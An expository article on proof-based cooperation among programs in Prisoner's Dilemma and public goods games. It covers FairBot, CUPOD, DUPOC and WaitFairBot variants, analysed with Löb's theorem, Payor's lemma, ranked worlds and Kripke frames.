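
Everyone cooperates at every rank, so PA proves that everyone cooperates.

The ring whose equations had no solution has exactly one solution when its members act on proofs. Member 1 cooperates if it can prove that member 2 cooperates, member 2 cooperates if it can prove that member 3 cooperates, and member 3 cooperates if it can prove that member 1 defects.

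| Rank | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | D |
| 2 | C | D | D |
| 3 and above | D | D | D |

Member 3 changes first, because member 1 cooperates at rank 0. The change reaches member 2 one rank later and member 1 one rank after that. All three defect in the real outcome. Member 3 defects even though member 1 does too, because PA cannot prove that member 1 defects, since member 1 cooperates at ranks 0, 1 and 2. PA+3 can prove it. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the programs they define, some system in the series PA+1, PA+2 and so on can prove what both programs do.

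Barasz and Herreshoff, two of the 2014 authors, wrote a program that works out the result for any two reasonably simple programs of this kind. LaVictoire recalls that the group found PrudentBot only after it had this tool.

### Programs that defect when they find a proof

Critch and colleagues study two programs that differ in their defaults. DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is FairBot with a limited proof search. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") searches for a proof that its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

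Critch and colleagues prove that two CUPODs with long enough proof searches defect against each other, while two such DUPOCs cooperate. Many readers of the work expected CUPODs to reach mutual cooperation more easily. CUPOD seems friendlier because it defects only on proof that its opponent defects too, so it never exploits an opponent. DUPOC guarantees only that it won't be exploited itself.

A CUPOD that meets a copy of itself defects only if it first proves that the copy will defect. Both CUPODs do defect, because a bounded version of Löb's theorem provides a fairly short proof of defection, which their searches find. The no-proof conjecture, as Critch and colleagues call it, wrongly predicts that the searches fail and both CUPODs cooperate by default. The reasoning behind it is that CUPODs seem to face the same regress as FairBots, and no finite proof can contain an infinite chain. Audiences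 who were asked about DUPOC reasoned the same way and expected it to defect by default, but its search also succeeds, so it cooperates.

A group version of CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that at least one other member defects. Let dᵢ be the sentence "member i defects", and let ∨ mean "or". With unlimited searches, the rule for member 1 in a group of three is

d₁ ↔ □(d₂ ∨ d₃).

Without the box, member 1 would defect if and only if at least one of the others did. This is the same as cooperating if and only if both others do, which was the unboxed equation for group FairBot. The two kinds of group therefore have the same unboxed equations and the same two solutions.

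The theorem of Critch and colleagues covers the two-program case, but the group proof for FairBots also works for group CUPODs with little change. Let N be the sentence "everyone defects".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N → (d₂ ∨ d₃) | N contains both parts |
| 2 | □N → □(d₂ ∨ d₃) | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 |
| 3 | □N → d₁ | Line 2 and member 1's code |
| 4 | □N → d₂ and □N → d₃ | The same steps for members 2 and 3 |
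| 5 | □N → N | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | N | Löb's theorem, from line 5 |

Each member finds a proof that the others defect, so all three keep their units and get 1 each instead of 2. The argument works for any group of at least two. The ranked worlds give the same result:

| Rank | What the members search for | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All provable, since there are no lower ranks | D | D | D |
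| 1 | All provable, since everyone defects at rank 0 | D | D | D |
| 2 and above | The same | D | D | D |

"Everyone cooperates" fails here for the same reason that "everyone defects" failed for group FairBots. PA would have to prove that the members' searches come up empty. (A single CUPOD among group FairBots is a different case, because they need a proof that it cooperates.)

Making the members more forgiving does not prevent mutual defection. Group CUPOD as defined above can take advantage of a contributor. In a group with a CooperateBot and a DefectBot, it proves that the DefectBot defects, keeps its unit and gets 5/3, while the CooperateBot gets 2/3. A more forgiving version defects only if it can prove that *all* the others defect, so as long as PA is sound, it never keeps its unit while anyone else contributes. Three of them still all defect, because N also implies d₂ ∧ d₃ and the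 rest of the proof is unchanged.

A program can even cause its own defection, regardless of its opponent. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The answer they give to one of their easier exercises is that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove this wrong by showing that DIMCID defects against every program if its search is long enough.

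Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if not p, then q", and defects if it finds one. This implication is true whenever p is true, so a proof of p can be turned into a proof of the implication, which makes DIMCID defect. Hence □p → p, and Löb's theorem gives p without using any information about q.

### The action that follows a proof

Group FairBots and group CUPODs play the same game and use the same logic, but they take different actions when their searches succeed. At rank 0 every search succeeds, so every member takes that action. Group FairBots all cooperate at rank 0, which is what they were trying to prove, so their searches also succeed at rank 1 and every later rank. Group CUPODs all defect at rank 0, and their searches also keep succeeding. In the ring, by contrast, member 1's cooperation at rank 0 contradicts what member 3 is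 trying to prove, and the initial pattern does not continue.

LaVictoire and his co-authors say in a footnote that "the positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot's criterion is positive because it cooperates when it finds a proof and defects only when the search fails. CUPOD also has a positive criterion, but for defecting.

The payoffs do not affect whether the programs cooperate because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, the programs do not refer to them. If the organiser of the public goods game halved the common pool instead of doubling it, three group FairBots would still contribute. Each would end with 1/2 instead of the 1 they would have had if all three had kept their units.

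Duclaux and colleagues prove, for two programs, that the actions' names don't matter. If C and D are exchanged everywhere in both programs' code, including in the sentences they try to prove, then C and D are exchanged in the outcome. CUPOD is DUPOC with the actions exchanged, so two CUPODs defect against each other just as two DUPOCs cooperate. Critch and colleagues had doubted this kind of symmetry argument because exchanging the letters in a program does not exchange them inside its proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this problem by adding two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that makes one of them 0 and the other 1 without specifying which. Exchanging the constants in every line of a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length, so a proof search succeeds exactly when the search with the actions exchanged does.

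This makes Löbian cooperation different from an older argument for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the 2014 paper attributes to Rapoport in the 1960s. According to that argument, two perfectly rational players in the same situation will make the same choice, so each should compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose the better. Douglas Hofstadter named this reasoning superrationality, and LaVictoire and his co-authors think their results support some of the intuitions behind it. The support is limited, because two identical CUPODs also make the same choice and can read each other's code, but neither compares the two outcomes, and both defect.

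Critch and colleagues see a practical risk for human institutions, which can also reveal their procedures to one another. Two institutions may be cooperating mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If each would defect once it could predict the other's defection, greater openness could make mutual defection a self-fulfilling prophecy. The paper suggests that institutions consider changing their policies before revealing their inner workings, so that they cooperate on evidence of cooperation instead of defecting on evidence of defection.

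## How one unprovable member makes the others defect

Three group FairBots contribute because PA proves that everyone does. Suppose member 3 is instead a program that PA does not prove cooperates. Member 1 still searches for a proof of a₂ ∧ a₃. Any such proof would give a proof of a₃ in one more line, but a₃ has no proof, so the search fails and member 1 keeps its unit. Member 2 keeps its unit for the same reason.

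This argument does not depend on what member 3 actually does. A program that always defects cannot be proved to cooperate, but neither can some programs that do cooperate. The two FairBots defect in either case, although the payoffs differ, and so do the changes, if any, that would restore cooperation.

### A member that always defects

Let member 3 be a DefectBot. PA proves from its code that a₃ is false, so PA also proves that a₂ ∧ a₃ is equivalent to 0 = 1. The rules of the two FairBots become

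a₁ ↔ □(0 = 1)

a₂ ↔ □(0 = 1).

Each would cooperate only if PA proved a contradiction. In the ranked worlds, this happens at rank 0 and nowhere else:

| Rank | Member 1 (FairBot) | Member 2 (FairBot) | Member 3 (DefectBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D |
| 1 and above | D | D | D |

All three keep their units and end with 1 each. A third FairBot in the DefectBot's place would have ended with 2, so the DefectBot's designer gained nothing by making it defect. But the group rule also leaves the two FairBots worse off than if both had contributed anyway, which would have given them 4/3 each and the DefectBot 7/3.

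PA+1 proves that the FairBots defect but PA does not, as in FairBot's two-player match against DefectBot. LaVictoire and his co-authors call this distinction essential. James Payor, after whom Payor's lemma is named, describes the same situation in a comment on Andrew Critch's post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Someone outside the formal system can see that cooperation is unprovable when the other player always defects, but inside the system one can prove only that no proof exists up to some given length.

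PA therefore cannot prove that group FairBot is unexploitable. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that such a proof would have to show that the program defects against DefectBot.

Limiting the searches does not change the outcome in this case. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DUPOC, the two-player FairBot with a limited search, defects against DefectBot whatever its proof bound, because a false sentence has no proof of any length. DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot only if the bound is large enough for the proof to fit.

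### A member that cooperates because a search fails

Now let member 3 be a group CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that at least one of the others defects.

| Rank | Member 1 (FairBot) | Member 2 (FairBot) | Member 3 (CUPOD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D |
| 1 and above | D | D | C |

At rank 0 every search succeeds, so the FairBots cooperate and the CUPOD defects. At rank 1 the FairBots' searches fail because the CUPOD defected at rank 0, and the CUPOD's search fails because the FairBots cooperated there. A search that fails at one rank fails at all higher ranks, so the second row is the real outcome.

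Only the CUPOD contributes, so it ends with 2/3 and the FairBots with 5/3 each. If all three had contributed, each would have ended with 2, which is 1/3 more for each FairBot and 4/3 more for the CUPOD. Being unexploitable protects a FairBot from defectors, but it can still keep its own unit while another member contributes.

According to the table, the CUPOD cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. Anyone who trusts PA, including the FairBots' designers, can therefore work out before the game that it cooperates. But the FairBots cannot use this knowledge, because they act only on what PA proves.

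If a second CUPOD replaces one of the FairBots, all three programs defect. Both CUPODs defect at rank 0, so each one's search for a defector also succeeds at every later rank. The remaining FairBot defects from rank 1 on, and all three end with 1.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that in a two-player match between a DUPOC and a CUPOD with the same large proof bound, the DUPOC defects and the CUPOD cooperates. They listed this as an open problem. They thought the difficulty was reasoning about one program's proof search running out when the other program cannot prove that it runs out.

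Duclaux and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2026 for their version of PA, and for every proof bound instead of only large ones. Their proof uses the result that exchanging C and D throughout both programs exchanges C and D in the outcome. This exchange turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the match is the same but with the players' positions swapped. The two programs must therefore play opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In Oesterheld's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUPOC gets four dollars and CUPOD gets none.

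This argument does not settle the group of three, because exchanging the actions turns two FairBots and a CUPOD into a different group, with two programs that defect on proof and one that cooperates on proof. For unlimited searches, the answer follows directly from the ranked worlds.

A member can be much more cooperative than CUPOD and still be unprovable. Duclaux and colleagues define CupodTrollBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent is the program CUPOD and otherwise cooperates. A group version might check whether either of the other members is CUPOD. Grouped with two FairBots, it contributes, but only because its search for a proof fails. With unlimited searches, PA cannot prove that the search fails, so the FairBots keep their units and the payoffs are the same as with a CUPOD in its place.

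With limited searches, PA can prove that a particular search fails, since there are only finitely many proofs to check. But Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof cannot always fit within the search's own bound. Their example is a program that searches for a proof that it defects against itself, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The search cannot succeed, because then the program would cooperate and PA would have proved a falsehood. The program therefore defects. If a proof that the search fails fitted within the bound, so would a proof that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

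It is not known whether DUPOC cooperates with CupodTrollBot. If DUPOC could find the proof it needs, PA would also have a surprisingly short proof that none of its own proofs up to about the same length ends in a contradiction, and nobody knows whether such short proofs exist.

### WaitFairBot and the choice of axioms

LaVictoire and his co-authors define a family of two-player programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. WaitFairBot cooperates if and only if PA+K is consistent and PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates with it. (PA+0 is PA.) In a group of three, take K = 0 and let member 3 require both of the others:

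a₃ ↔ ¬□(0 = 1) ∧ □(a₁ ∧ a₂),

where ¬ means "not". This is the rule of group FairBot with one extra condition, that PA is consistent. The condition is true, so it might seem harmless. But with two ordinary FairBots the result is as follows:

| Rank | Member 1 (FairBot) | Member 2 (FairBot) | Member 3 (WaitFairBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D |
| 1 | D | D | C |
| 2 and above | D | D | D |

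The extra condition makes WaitFairBot defect at rank 0. The FairBots therefore defect from rank 1, and WaitFairBot defects from rank 2. Everyone gets a payoff of 1. Three WaitFairBots do no better, since they all defect at every rank even though they are copies.

Suppose now that the two FairBots search for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. A sentence is provable in PA+1 if it is true at every rank from 1 up, so WaitFairBot's defection at rank 0 no longer matters to them:

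| Rank | Member 1 (FairBot in PA+1) | Member 2 (FairBot in PA+1) | Member 3 (WaitFairBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D |
| 1 and above | C | C | C |

All three contribute and end with 2, but only if both FairBots search in PA+1. If member 2 searches in PA instead, it defects from rank 1 on, and the other two defect from rank 2 on. Everyone then gets 1 because one member's proof system lacks one axiom.

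In a 2025 post, *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Abram Demski criticized Löbian cooperation for this kind of sensitivity. Demski writes that the choice between PA and PA+1 can determine whether programs that rely on Löb's theorem cooperate, even though someone confident that both systems are sound should, intuitively, not care much which one they reason in. Demski thinks the problem is worst for a general decision procedure that looks for the best consequence it can prove of each available action.

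The complaint does not hold for groups made up only of FairBots. Such a group cooperates even if its members variously search in PA, in PA+1 and in PA with a false axiom, because the proof of cooperation uses only PA. The choice of system matters when some other member's cooperation depends on an axiom that PA lacks. More exactly, suppose a FairBot defects when it searches in PA. Switching it to PA+1 makes it cooperate if and only if, after the switch, PA+1 proves that the members it requires cooperate and PA does not prove this. If PA proved it too, the FairBot would have cooperated before the switch. If PA+1 does not prove it either, as when a required member is a DefectBot, the FairBot still defects.

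The group with a CUPOD shows how the members' systems compare with one another. Let both FairBots search in PA+n and the CUPOD in PA+m. Working through the ranks gives one of three outcomes:

| Systems | FairBots | CUPOD | Payoff to each FairBot | Payoff to the CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n greater than m | C | C | 2 | 2 |
| n equal to m | D | C | 5/3 | 2/3 |
| n less than m | D | D | 1 | 1 |

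When the systems are equally strong, the CUPOD contributes alone, as it did when all three searched in PA.

To cooperate, the FairBots must prove that the CUPOD's search fails, which requires proving that the system it searches in is consistent. The FairBots, searching in PA+n, can prove the consistency of the CUPOD's system, PA+m, only if n is greater than m. If the CUPOD has the stronger system, it can prove that the FairBots' searches fail, and so it defects too.

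Stronger axioms do not solve the problem in general, because the two FairBots need PA+(K+1) or more for a WaitFairBot with a given K, and K can be any number. LaVictoire and his co-authors state that every program in their class that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omit the full proof because of its length but sketch the idea in a footnote. WaitFairBot defects at every rank up to K, just as DefectBot does. A program that defects against DefectBot does so at every rank above some number n. If K is larger than n, the program already defects against WaitFairBot at rank K, so WaitFairBot has no proof of cooperation to act on.

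### How far defection spreads

Suppose each member has a list of the members it requires, which need not include everyone else, and cooperates if and only if it can prove that all the members on its list cooperate. A chain of requirements leads from one member to another if the first requires the second, either directly or through any number of other members.

A member that follows this rule defects if a chain of requirements leads from it to an unprovable member. The proof starts at the far end of the chain, where a member j requires the unprovable member u. A proof of what j needs would contain a proof that u cooperates, and there is none, so j defects. Since PA is sound, it does not prove the false sentence "j cooperates", so j is also unprovable. By the same argument, any member that requires j defects, and so does every earlier member of the chain.

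The member at the end of the chain may cooperate, as the CUPOD does, but every member whose chain leads to it defects because there is no proof that the last member cooperates.

The other members that follow the rule all cooperate. Let G be the set of these members. No chain leads from any of them to an unprovable program of another kind, so every program whose cooperation a member of G requires is either in G or a program, such as CooperateBot, that PA proves to cooperate. If PA proved that all of G cooperate, each member of G would therefore have the proof it needs and would cooperate. PA proves this conditional, so by Löb's theorem all of G cooperate.

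Consider a public goods game with five players, in which the organiser again doubles the pool and divides it equally.

| Member | Requires | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | C | 6/5 |
| 2 | 3 | C | 6/5 |
| 3 | 1 | C | 6/5 |
| 4 | 1 and 5 | D | 11/5 |
| 5 (DefectBot) | Nobody | D | 11/5 |

Members 1, 2 and 3 require one another's cooperation in a ring, and none of them requires the cooperation of anyone outside it. They contribute three units, which become six, and each player receives 6/5. Member 4 requires the DefectBot's cooperation, so it defects and keeps its unit.

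If member 3 also requires member 4, it has a chain to the DefectBot through member 4. Member 2 then has one through member 3, and member 1 has one through member 2. All five keep their units and end with 1. In the ranked worlds, member 4 defects from rank 1 onward, member 3 from rank 2, member 2 from rank 3 and member 1 from rank 4, so it takes PA+4 to prove that member 1 defects.

Shorter lists of requirements limit how far defection spreads, but they also let other players free-ride. In the first version of the example, members 4 and 5 end with 1 more than each contributor. Contributors can also lose out if their lists are too short. If only members 1 and 2 contributed, each requiring just the other, they would end with 4/5 each, less than the 1 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Both would still count as unexploitable, because neither would ever contribute while a member it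 requires defects. With a doubled pool, contributors do better than under universal defection only if more than half of the group contributes.

### The price of unanimity

When each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that all the other members will, one member whose cooperation can't be proved makes every FairBot defect. Larger groups are more likely to contain such a member. If each member's cooperation is provable with probability 0.95, independently of the rest, the probability that this holds for all n members is 0.95^n.

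| Members | Probability that all are provable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

A group of 14 or more members is more likely to fail than to cooperate. A group of 50 has a 0.95 chance of cooperating only if each member has about a 0.999 chance of being provable. If the unprovable members defect, the average payoff in the public goods game is 1.60 for ten members and 1.08 for fifty, compared with 2 when cooperation is certain. These figures rest on the strong assumption that whether one member is provable is independent of whether the others are. Programs that share a template or come from the same team will tend to be all provable or all unprovable, which makes unanimity more likely than the table shows.

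The protection against free-riding is also less worthwhile in larger groups. In a group of three, a single free-rider lowers the payoff of the two contributors from 2 to 4/3, and the collapse lowers it to 1. In a group of fifty, 49 contributors and one free-rider would leave each contributor with 1.96. The unanimous rule leaves each of them with 1, so they each lose 0.96 to prevent a free ride that would have lowered their payoff by 0.04. Requiring only a quorum is one remedy, but it gives up the guarantee that nobody profits by defecting.

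Critch and colleagues present DUPOC's strictness as an advantage. DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that its opponent will cooperate, so a program with tangled code gains nothing by cooperating, and designers have a reason to write programs that others can analyse. This argument is persuasive where designers can respond to that incentive. The designer of a CUPOD could make its cooperation provable by having it cooperate when it finds a proof that the others will, instead of by default. The designer of a WaitFairBot could delete a condition that everyone already believes.

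Other programs are unprovable for reasons that their designers cannot easily remove. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives the example of a large neural network, whose output may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about. Levine notes that FairBot distinguishes only between statements it has proved and statements it has not, while a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need degrees of confidence. A group FairBot therefore defects when a member is almost certain to cooperate but cannot be proved to, just as it does when a member is certain to defect.

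In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, a post from March 2023, Payor says that members of a human group should raise the alarm when they find that something important about a colleague is illegible to the others, and that a group that cannot establish that it is trustworthy may have to dissolve and reorganise. Payor also suggests entrusting much of the checking to a few leaders whom everyone can read, but warns that this arrangement can be manipulated if the leaders' checks are unreliable. People can make these repairs because they can find out who the illegible member is and talk about it. A group FairBot's code has no such step, so when its proof search fails, it keeps its unit, whichever member caused the failure.

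## A shorter proof of group cooperation through Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the self-referring sentence S and the step from □X to □□X. In February 2023 Andrew Critch published *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which gives a rule under which three programs cooperate. The proof that they cooperate is shorter and uses neither S nor that step. It uses a lemma that Critch credits to James Payor.

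A member that follows Critch's rule cooperates if and only if it can prove a conditional: *if* there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does cooperate. In symbols,

aᵢ ↔ □(□E → E).

Critch describes this as checking that the group is trustworthy before joining it. A group is trustworthy if a proof that it will cooperate would be enough to make it cooperate. Group FairBot needs a proof that the others will cooperate. Critch's rule seems to require less, only a proof that E would be true if E were provable.

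### The lemma in six lines

Payor's lemma: if PA proves □(□X → X) → X, then PA proves X.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X → (□X → X) | If X is true, any conditional that ends in X is true |
| 2 | □X → □(□X → X) | Necessitation and distributivity, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□X → X) → X | The lemma's premise |
| 4 | □X → X | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□X → X) | Necessitation, from line 4 |
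| 6 | X | Lines 5 and 3 |

For the group, let X be E. Each member's code gives □(□E → E) → aᵢ, and the three implications together give □(□E → E) → E, which is the premise in line 3, so PA proves E. Line 4 is the conditional that every member is trying to prove, so all three searches succeed and each player ends with 2 units. The same six-line proof works for a larger group, with one implication for each member.

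Suppose E, the statement that every member cooperates, had a proof. Then the conditional "if E is provable, then E" would also have a proof, because its conclusion would. Every member would find that proof and cooperate, so E would be true. This argument proves the conditional without assuming that E has a proof. The members therefore find a proof of the conditional and cooperate.

The proof in the table uses only propositional logic, necessitation and distributivity. It needs no auxiliary sentence because the members' rule already has the self-referring structure that S supplies in the proof of Löb's theorem. Critch first stated the premise as an equivalence, then noticed that one direction was enough. A CooperateBot can therefore belong to the group, as it can to a group of FairBots.

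Modal logics that contain these two rules are called normal, and *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma holds in all of them. Löb's theorem holds in only some of them. For example, if □X means "X is known" and whatever is known is true, then □X → X is an axiom for every X, and adding Löb's theorem would make every sentence provable. According to LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma*, people have proposed the lemma as a replacement for Löb's theorem because it is simpler and might carry over to programs that reason with probabilities.

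Critch counts about 6 lines of logic for the proof through Payor's lemma and about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem. The tables for group FairBot are consistent with the second count, since they take seven lines to derive □E → E and ten more to derive E. But part of the difference comes from how the rules are worded. If the FairBots use the "everyone, myself included" version, □E → E follows immediately from their code, and the comparison is between six lines and eleven.

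### One box for three proof systems

Critch's theorem lets the three members search in different formal systems, provided that each system contains PA. Write □₁X for "member 1's system proves X", and likewise for the others. Let □\*X mean that all three systems prove X:

□\*X ↔ (□₁X ∧ □₂X ∧ □₃X).

Member i then cooperates if and only if □ᵢ(□\*E → E). It searches for a proof in its own system, but the sentence it tries to prove refers to all three systems.

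The lemma applies to □\* because the combined box obeys both rules. If PA proves X, so does each of the larger systems, and PA can check the three proofs. Distributivity holds for each system separately, so it holds for all three together. If □\*(□\*E → E) is true, every member's search succeeds, so PA proves the lemma's premise and hence E. This argument requires less of the common core than the earlier one for FairBots with different systems, because each system has to contain PA but PA does not have to prove in general that it does.

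Readers discussed whether the combined box describes a formal system of its own. It does if each member's system adds finitely many axioms to PA. The combined system is then PA plus one sentence, formed by joining each member's extra axioms with "and" and joining the three results with "or". If one of two members uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the axiom that PA is inconsistent, the added sentence is "PA is consistent or PA is inconsistent", which is a logical truth. The statements that both systems prove are therefore exactly those that PA proves. One commenter noted that the two rules are enough to prove the theorem, whether or not such a system exists.

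### A conditional that is true for the wrong reason

Suppose that member 3 is a DefectBot and that the other two follow Critch's rule in PA. PA proves that E is false, so the conditional □E → E becomes

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

This is the sentence that PA is consistent. Members 1 and 2 would contribute only if PA proved its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out, so both keep their units.

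| Rank | □E → E | Members 1 and 2 | Member 3 (DefectBot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | False | C | D |
| 1 and above | True | D | D |

The conditional is true at every rank except the lowest because E has no proof, not because a proof of E would lead to cooperation. Members 1 and 2 keep their units only because PA cannot prove the conditional.

Readers of Critch's post found this disturbing. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so a member that proved no argument for cooperation exists would cooperate. One reader called this property selfless and self-destructive and asked why any agent would choose to have it.

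Payor replied that a member can never find such a proof, because PA cannot prove that an unlimited search fails. Payor conceded that the construction might work because "two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out", and attributed both to □ allowing proofs of any size. The lengths in the rule must therefore be chosen carefully when searches have limits.

The reply is correct if everyone uses PA, but it leaves a gap in the version with several proof systems. Suppose member 1 searches in PA, member 2 searches in PA+1, and member 3 is a DefectBot. A DefectBot searches for nothing, so we can count its system as PA. The combined box then means provability in PA, so the conditional again amounts to the consistency of PA. Member 1 cannot prove this, but member 2 can, because PA+1 has it as its extra axiom. Member 2 therefore contributes alone and gets 2/3, while the others get 5/3 each.

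Member 2's axioms, PA+1, are sound. A group FairBot that searched in PA+1 would have kept its unit, because PA+1 does not prove that a DefectBot cooperates. Critch's theorem remains true, since it covers only groups in which every member meets the theorem's conditions. But a member of a mixed group can be exploited. A member can prevent this by using its own system for both boxes, so that it cooperates if and only if □ᵢ(□ᵢE → E). The proof that members with different systems cooperate then needs Löb's theorem again.

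The safety of a group that uses a single system also depends on Löb's theorem, although Critch presents Payor's lemma as a way to build unexploitable programs without the theorem. If a member cooperates, it follows directly only that PA proves □E → E. This conditional is true even when the group contains a DefectBot, so its truth doesn't guarantee that everyone cooperates. But by Löb's theorem, if PA proves the conditional, it also proves E, and since PA is sound, everyone then cooperates.

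### Whether this is a new rule

With unlimited searches in PA, a member that follows Critch's rule acts exactly like a group FairBot. Two implications are enough to show this:

1. □E → □(□E → E), which is line 2 of Payor's lemma.
2. □(□E → E) → □E, which is Löb's axiom.

Together they turn Critch's rule into aᵢ ↔ □E, the "everyone, myself included" version of the group rule, which is equivalent to group FairBot's. The derivation assumes nothing about the other members, so replacing a group FairBot with a program that follows Critch's rule never changes what anyone does, even though Critch's rule appears weaker.

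In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski explains the equivalence in everyday terms by calling □X belief, □X → X reliability, and □(□X → X) trust, meaning belief in one's own reliability. By Löb's theorem, trust and belief are equivalent. Demski warns that this depends on the theorem, so the two rules may not be equivalent if members hold beliefs with probabilities instead of proving them.

Payor's own rule for two players is slightly different. With a for "this program cooperates" and b for "its opponent cooperates", it is

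a ↔ □(□a → b).

The program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would respond to a proof of its cooperation by cooperating. In a comment on Critch's post, Payor showed that this is FairBot's rule:

1. a → □a, because a is equivalent to a sentence that begins with □, and internal necessitation applies to such sentences.
2. a → □□a, by internal necessitation again.
3. a → (□□a → □b), by distributivity, from the rule.
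4. a → □b, from the second and third formulas.
5. □b → a, because a proof of b gives a proof of □a → b.

So a ↔ □b. The steps are the same if b means "all the others cooperate", and the result is then group FairBot's rule.

The equivalence still surprised people three years later. In March 2026 *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* presented a "Payorian FairBot" as a different program from the original FairBot. In July its writer, transhumanist_atom_understander, posted a follow-up titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot". *Is there only one FairBot?* then asked whether every unexploitable program that cooperates with itself must be FairBot, at least among programs that don't examine how their opponents treat third programs.

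A commenter worked out the answer with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If the rule has no nested boxes, it is equivalent to one of four: always defect, cooperate only if PA is inconsistent, follow WaitFairBot's rule with K = 0, or follow FairBot's. Of these, only FairBot cooperates with itself. Nested boxes allow other possibilities, such as the □□o program.

One of Payor's constructions is of this other kind. In *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor lets a group agree on a shared process or leader, which either activates or does not. Let x be "the process activates". The rules are

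aᵢ ↔ □x for every member, and x ↔ □(□x → E).

PA proves □x → E from the members' code. By necessitation it also proves □(□x → E), so the process activates. PA has thus proved x, and every member finds a proof of x and cooperates. The process follows Payor's two-player rule with E in the opponent's place, so x is equivalent to □E and each member's rule becomes □□E, which is weaker than group FairBot's rule. Members' behaviour changes slightly because the process now does part of their checking.

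For the other rules, the short proof is still useful despite the equivalence. We still need Löb's theorem to show that a group of ordinary FairBots satisfies the premise of Payor's lemma, but a programmer can avoid that step by writing Critch's rule into the code.

Not every member has to use the longer rule. If members 1 and 2 follow Critch's rule and member 3 is a group FairBot, a proof of E would make all three cooperate, so PA proves □E → E. By necessitation, PA proves □(□E → E), which is the condition for members 1 and 2 to cooperate, so PA proves a₁ ∧ a₂. By necessitation again, PA proves □(a₁ ∧ a₂), so member 3 cooperates too. The two-player version resembles what Payor calls the cleanest two-agent construction, which pairs a program that follows Payor's rule with a FairBot. If a group contains two FairBots, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, and the argument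 needs Löb's theorem.

### Ruling out an endless regress

Possible worlds make the difference between the two wordings easier to see. The ranked worlds all lead down to rank 0, where every search succeeds, so no chain of worlds is endless. Löb's theorem holds in the tables for this reason. Necessitation and distributivity don't need that restriction, so they also hold in an endless chain of worlds, each of which sees the ones after it.

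Group FairBots can all defect at every world in such a chain. Each world has access to another where they all defect, so □(all the others cooperate) is false for each member, and each member defects. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) describes the two-player case as a circle of suspicion in which each player defects because the other might, and nothing in the definition of fairness breaks the circle.

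Members that follow Critch's rule cannot all defect at every world. If they did, □E would be false everywhere. Then □E → E would be true everywhere, and so would □(□E → E). The rule would therefore require everyone to cooperate, which is a contradiction.

The general proof looks at only three worlds. Suppose that E is false somewhere.

| World | What is true there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First | E is false | Supposition |
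| Second, which the first sees | □E is true and E is false | A member defects at the first world, so the conditional fails at some world it sees |
| Third, which the second sees | E is false | A member defects at the second world, so the conditional fails again |

But □E is true at the second world, so E must be true at the third. The contradiction means that E is false nowhere.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gives the two-player version of this proof and interprets the worlds as simulations. The second world is the first player's simulation of its opponent, assuming that a proof of the first player's cooperation exists. The third is the simulated opponent's own simulation of the first player. The assumption already determines what the simulated opponent finds, so the reasoning ends there. According to the writer, this proof goes two worlds below the first, and the same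 kind of proof for the original FairBot went four worlds deep.

*How to read tableaux* (2026) prints that longer proof, largely to show how hard it is to read. A tableau is a tree-shaped proof in which one assumes the opposite of the conclusion and looks for a contradiction on every branch. The number four is specific to this method, which has to bring in the sentence S from outside. The ranked worlds give the FairBots' result in two rows, but only because they rule out endless chains from the start.

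A comment on *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* treats the worlds as days. Under Critch's rule, a member then defects today if and only if someone defected yesterday even though everyone had cooperated the day before that. Suppose someone defects today. Then someone defected yesterday, and everyone cooperated the day before that. But by the same rule, yesterday's defection requires that someone defected two days ago, which contradicts everyone having cooperated that day. So nobody ever defects.

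The post rewords Payor's two-player rule in terms of betrayal. A player betrays its opponent if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates but the player defects. A fair player cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. Such a player never betrays anyone, because if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, there is also a proof that the opponent does not betray, and so the fair player cooperates. Two fair players can each prove that the other won't betray them, so both cooperate.

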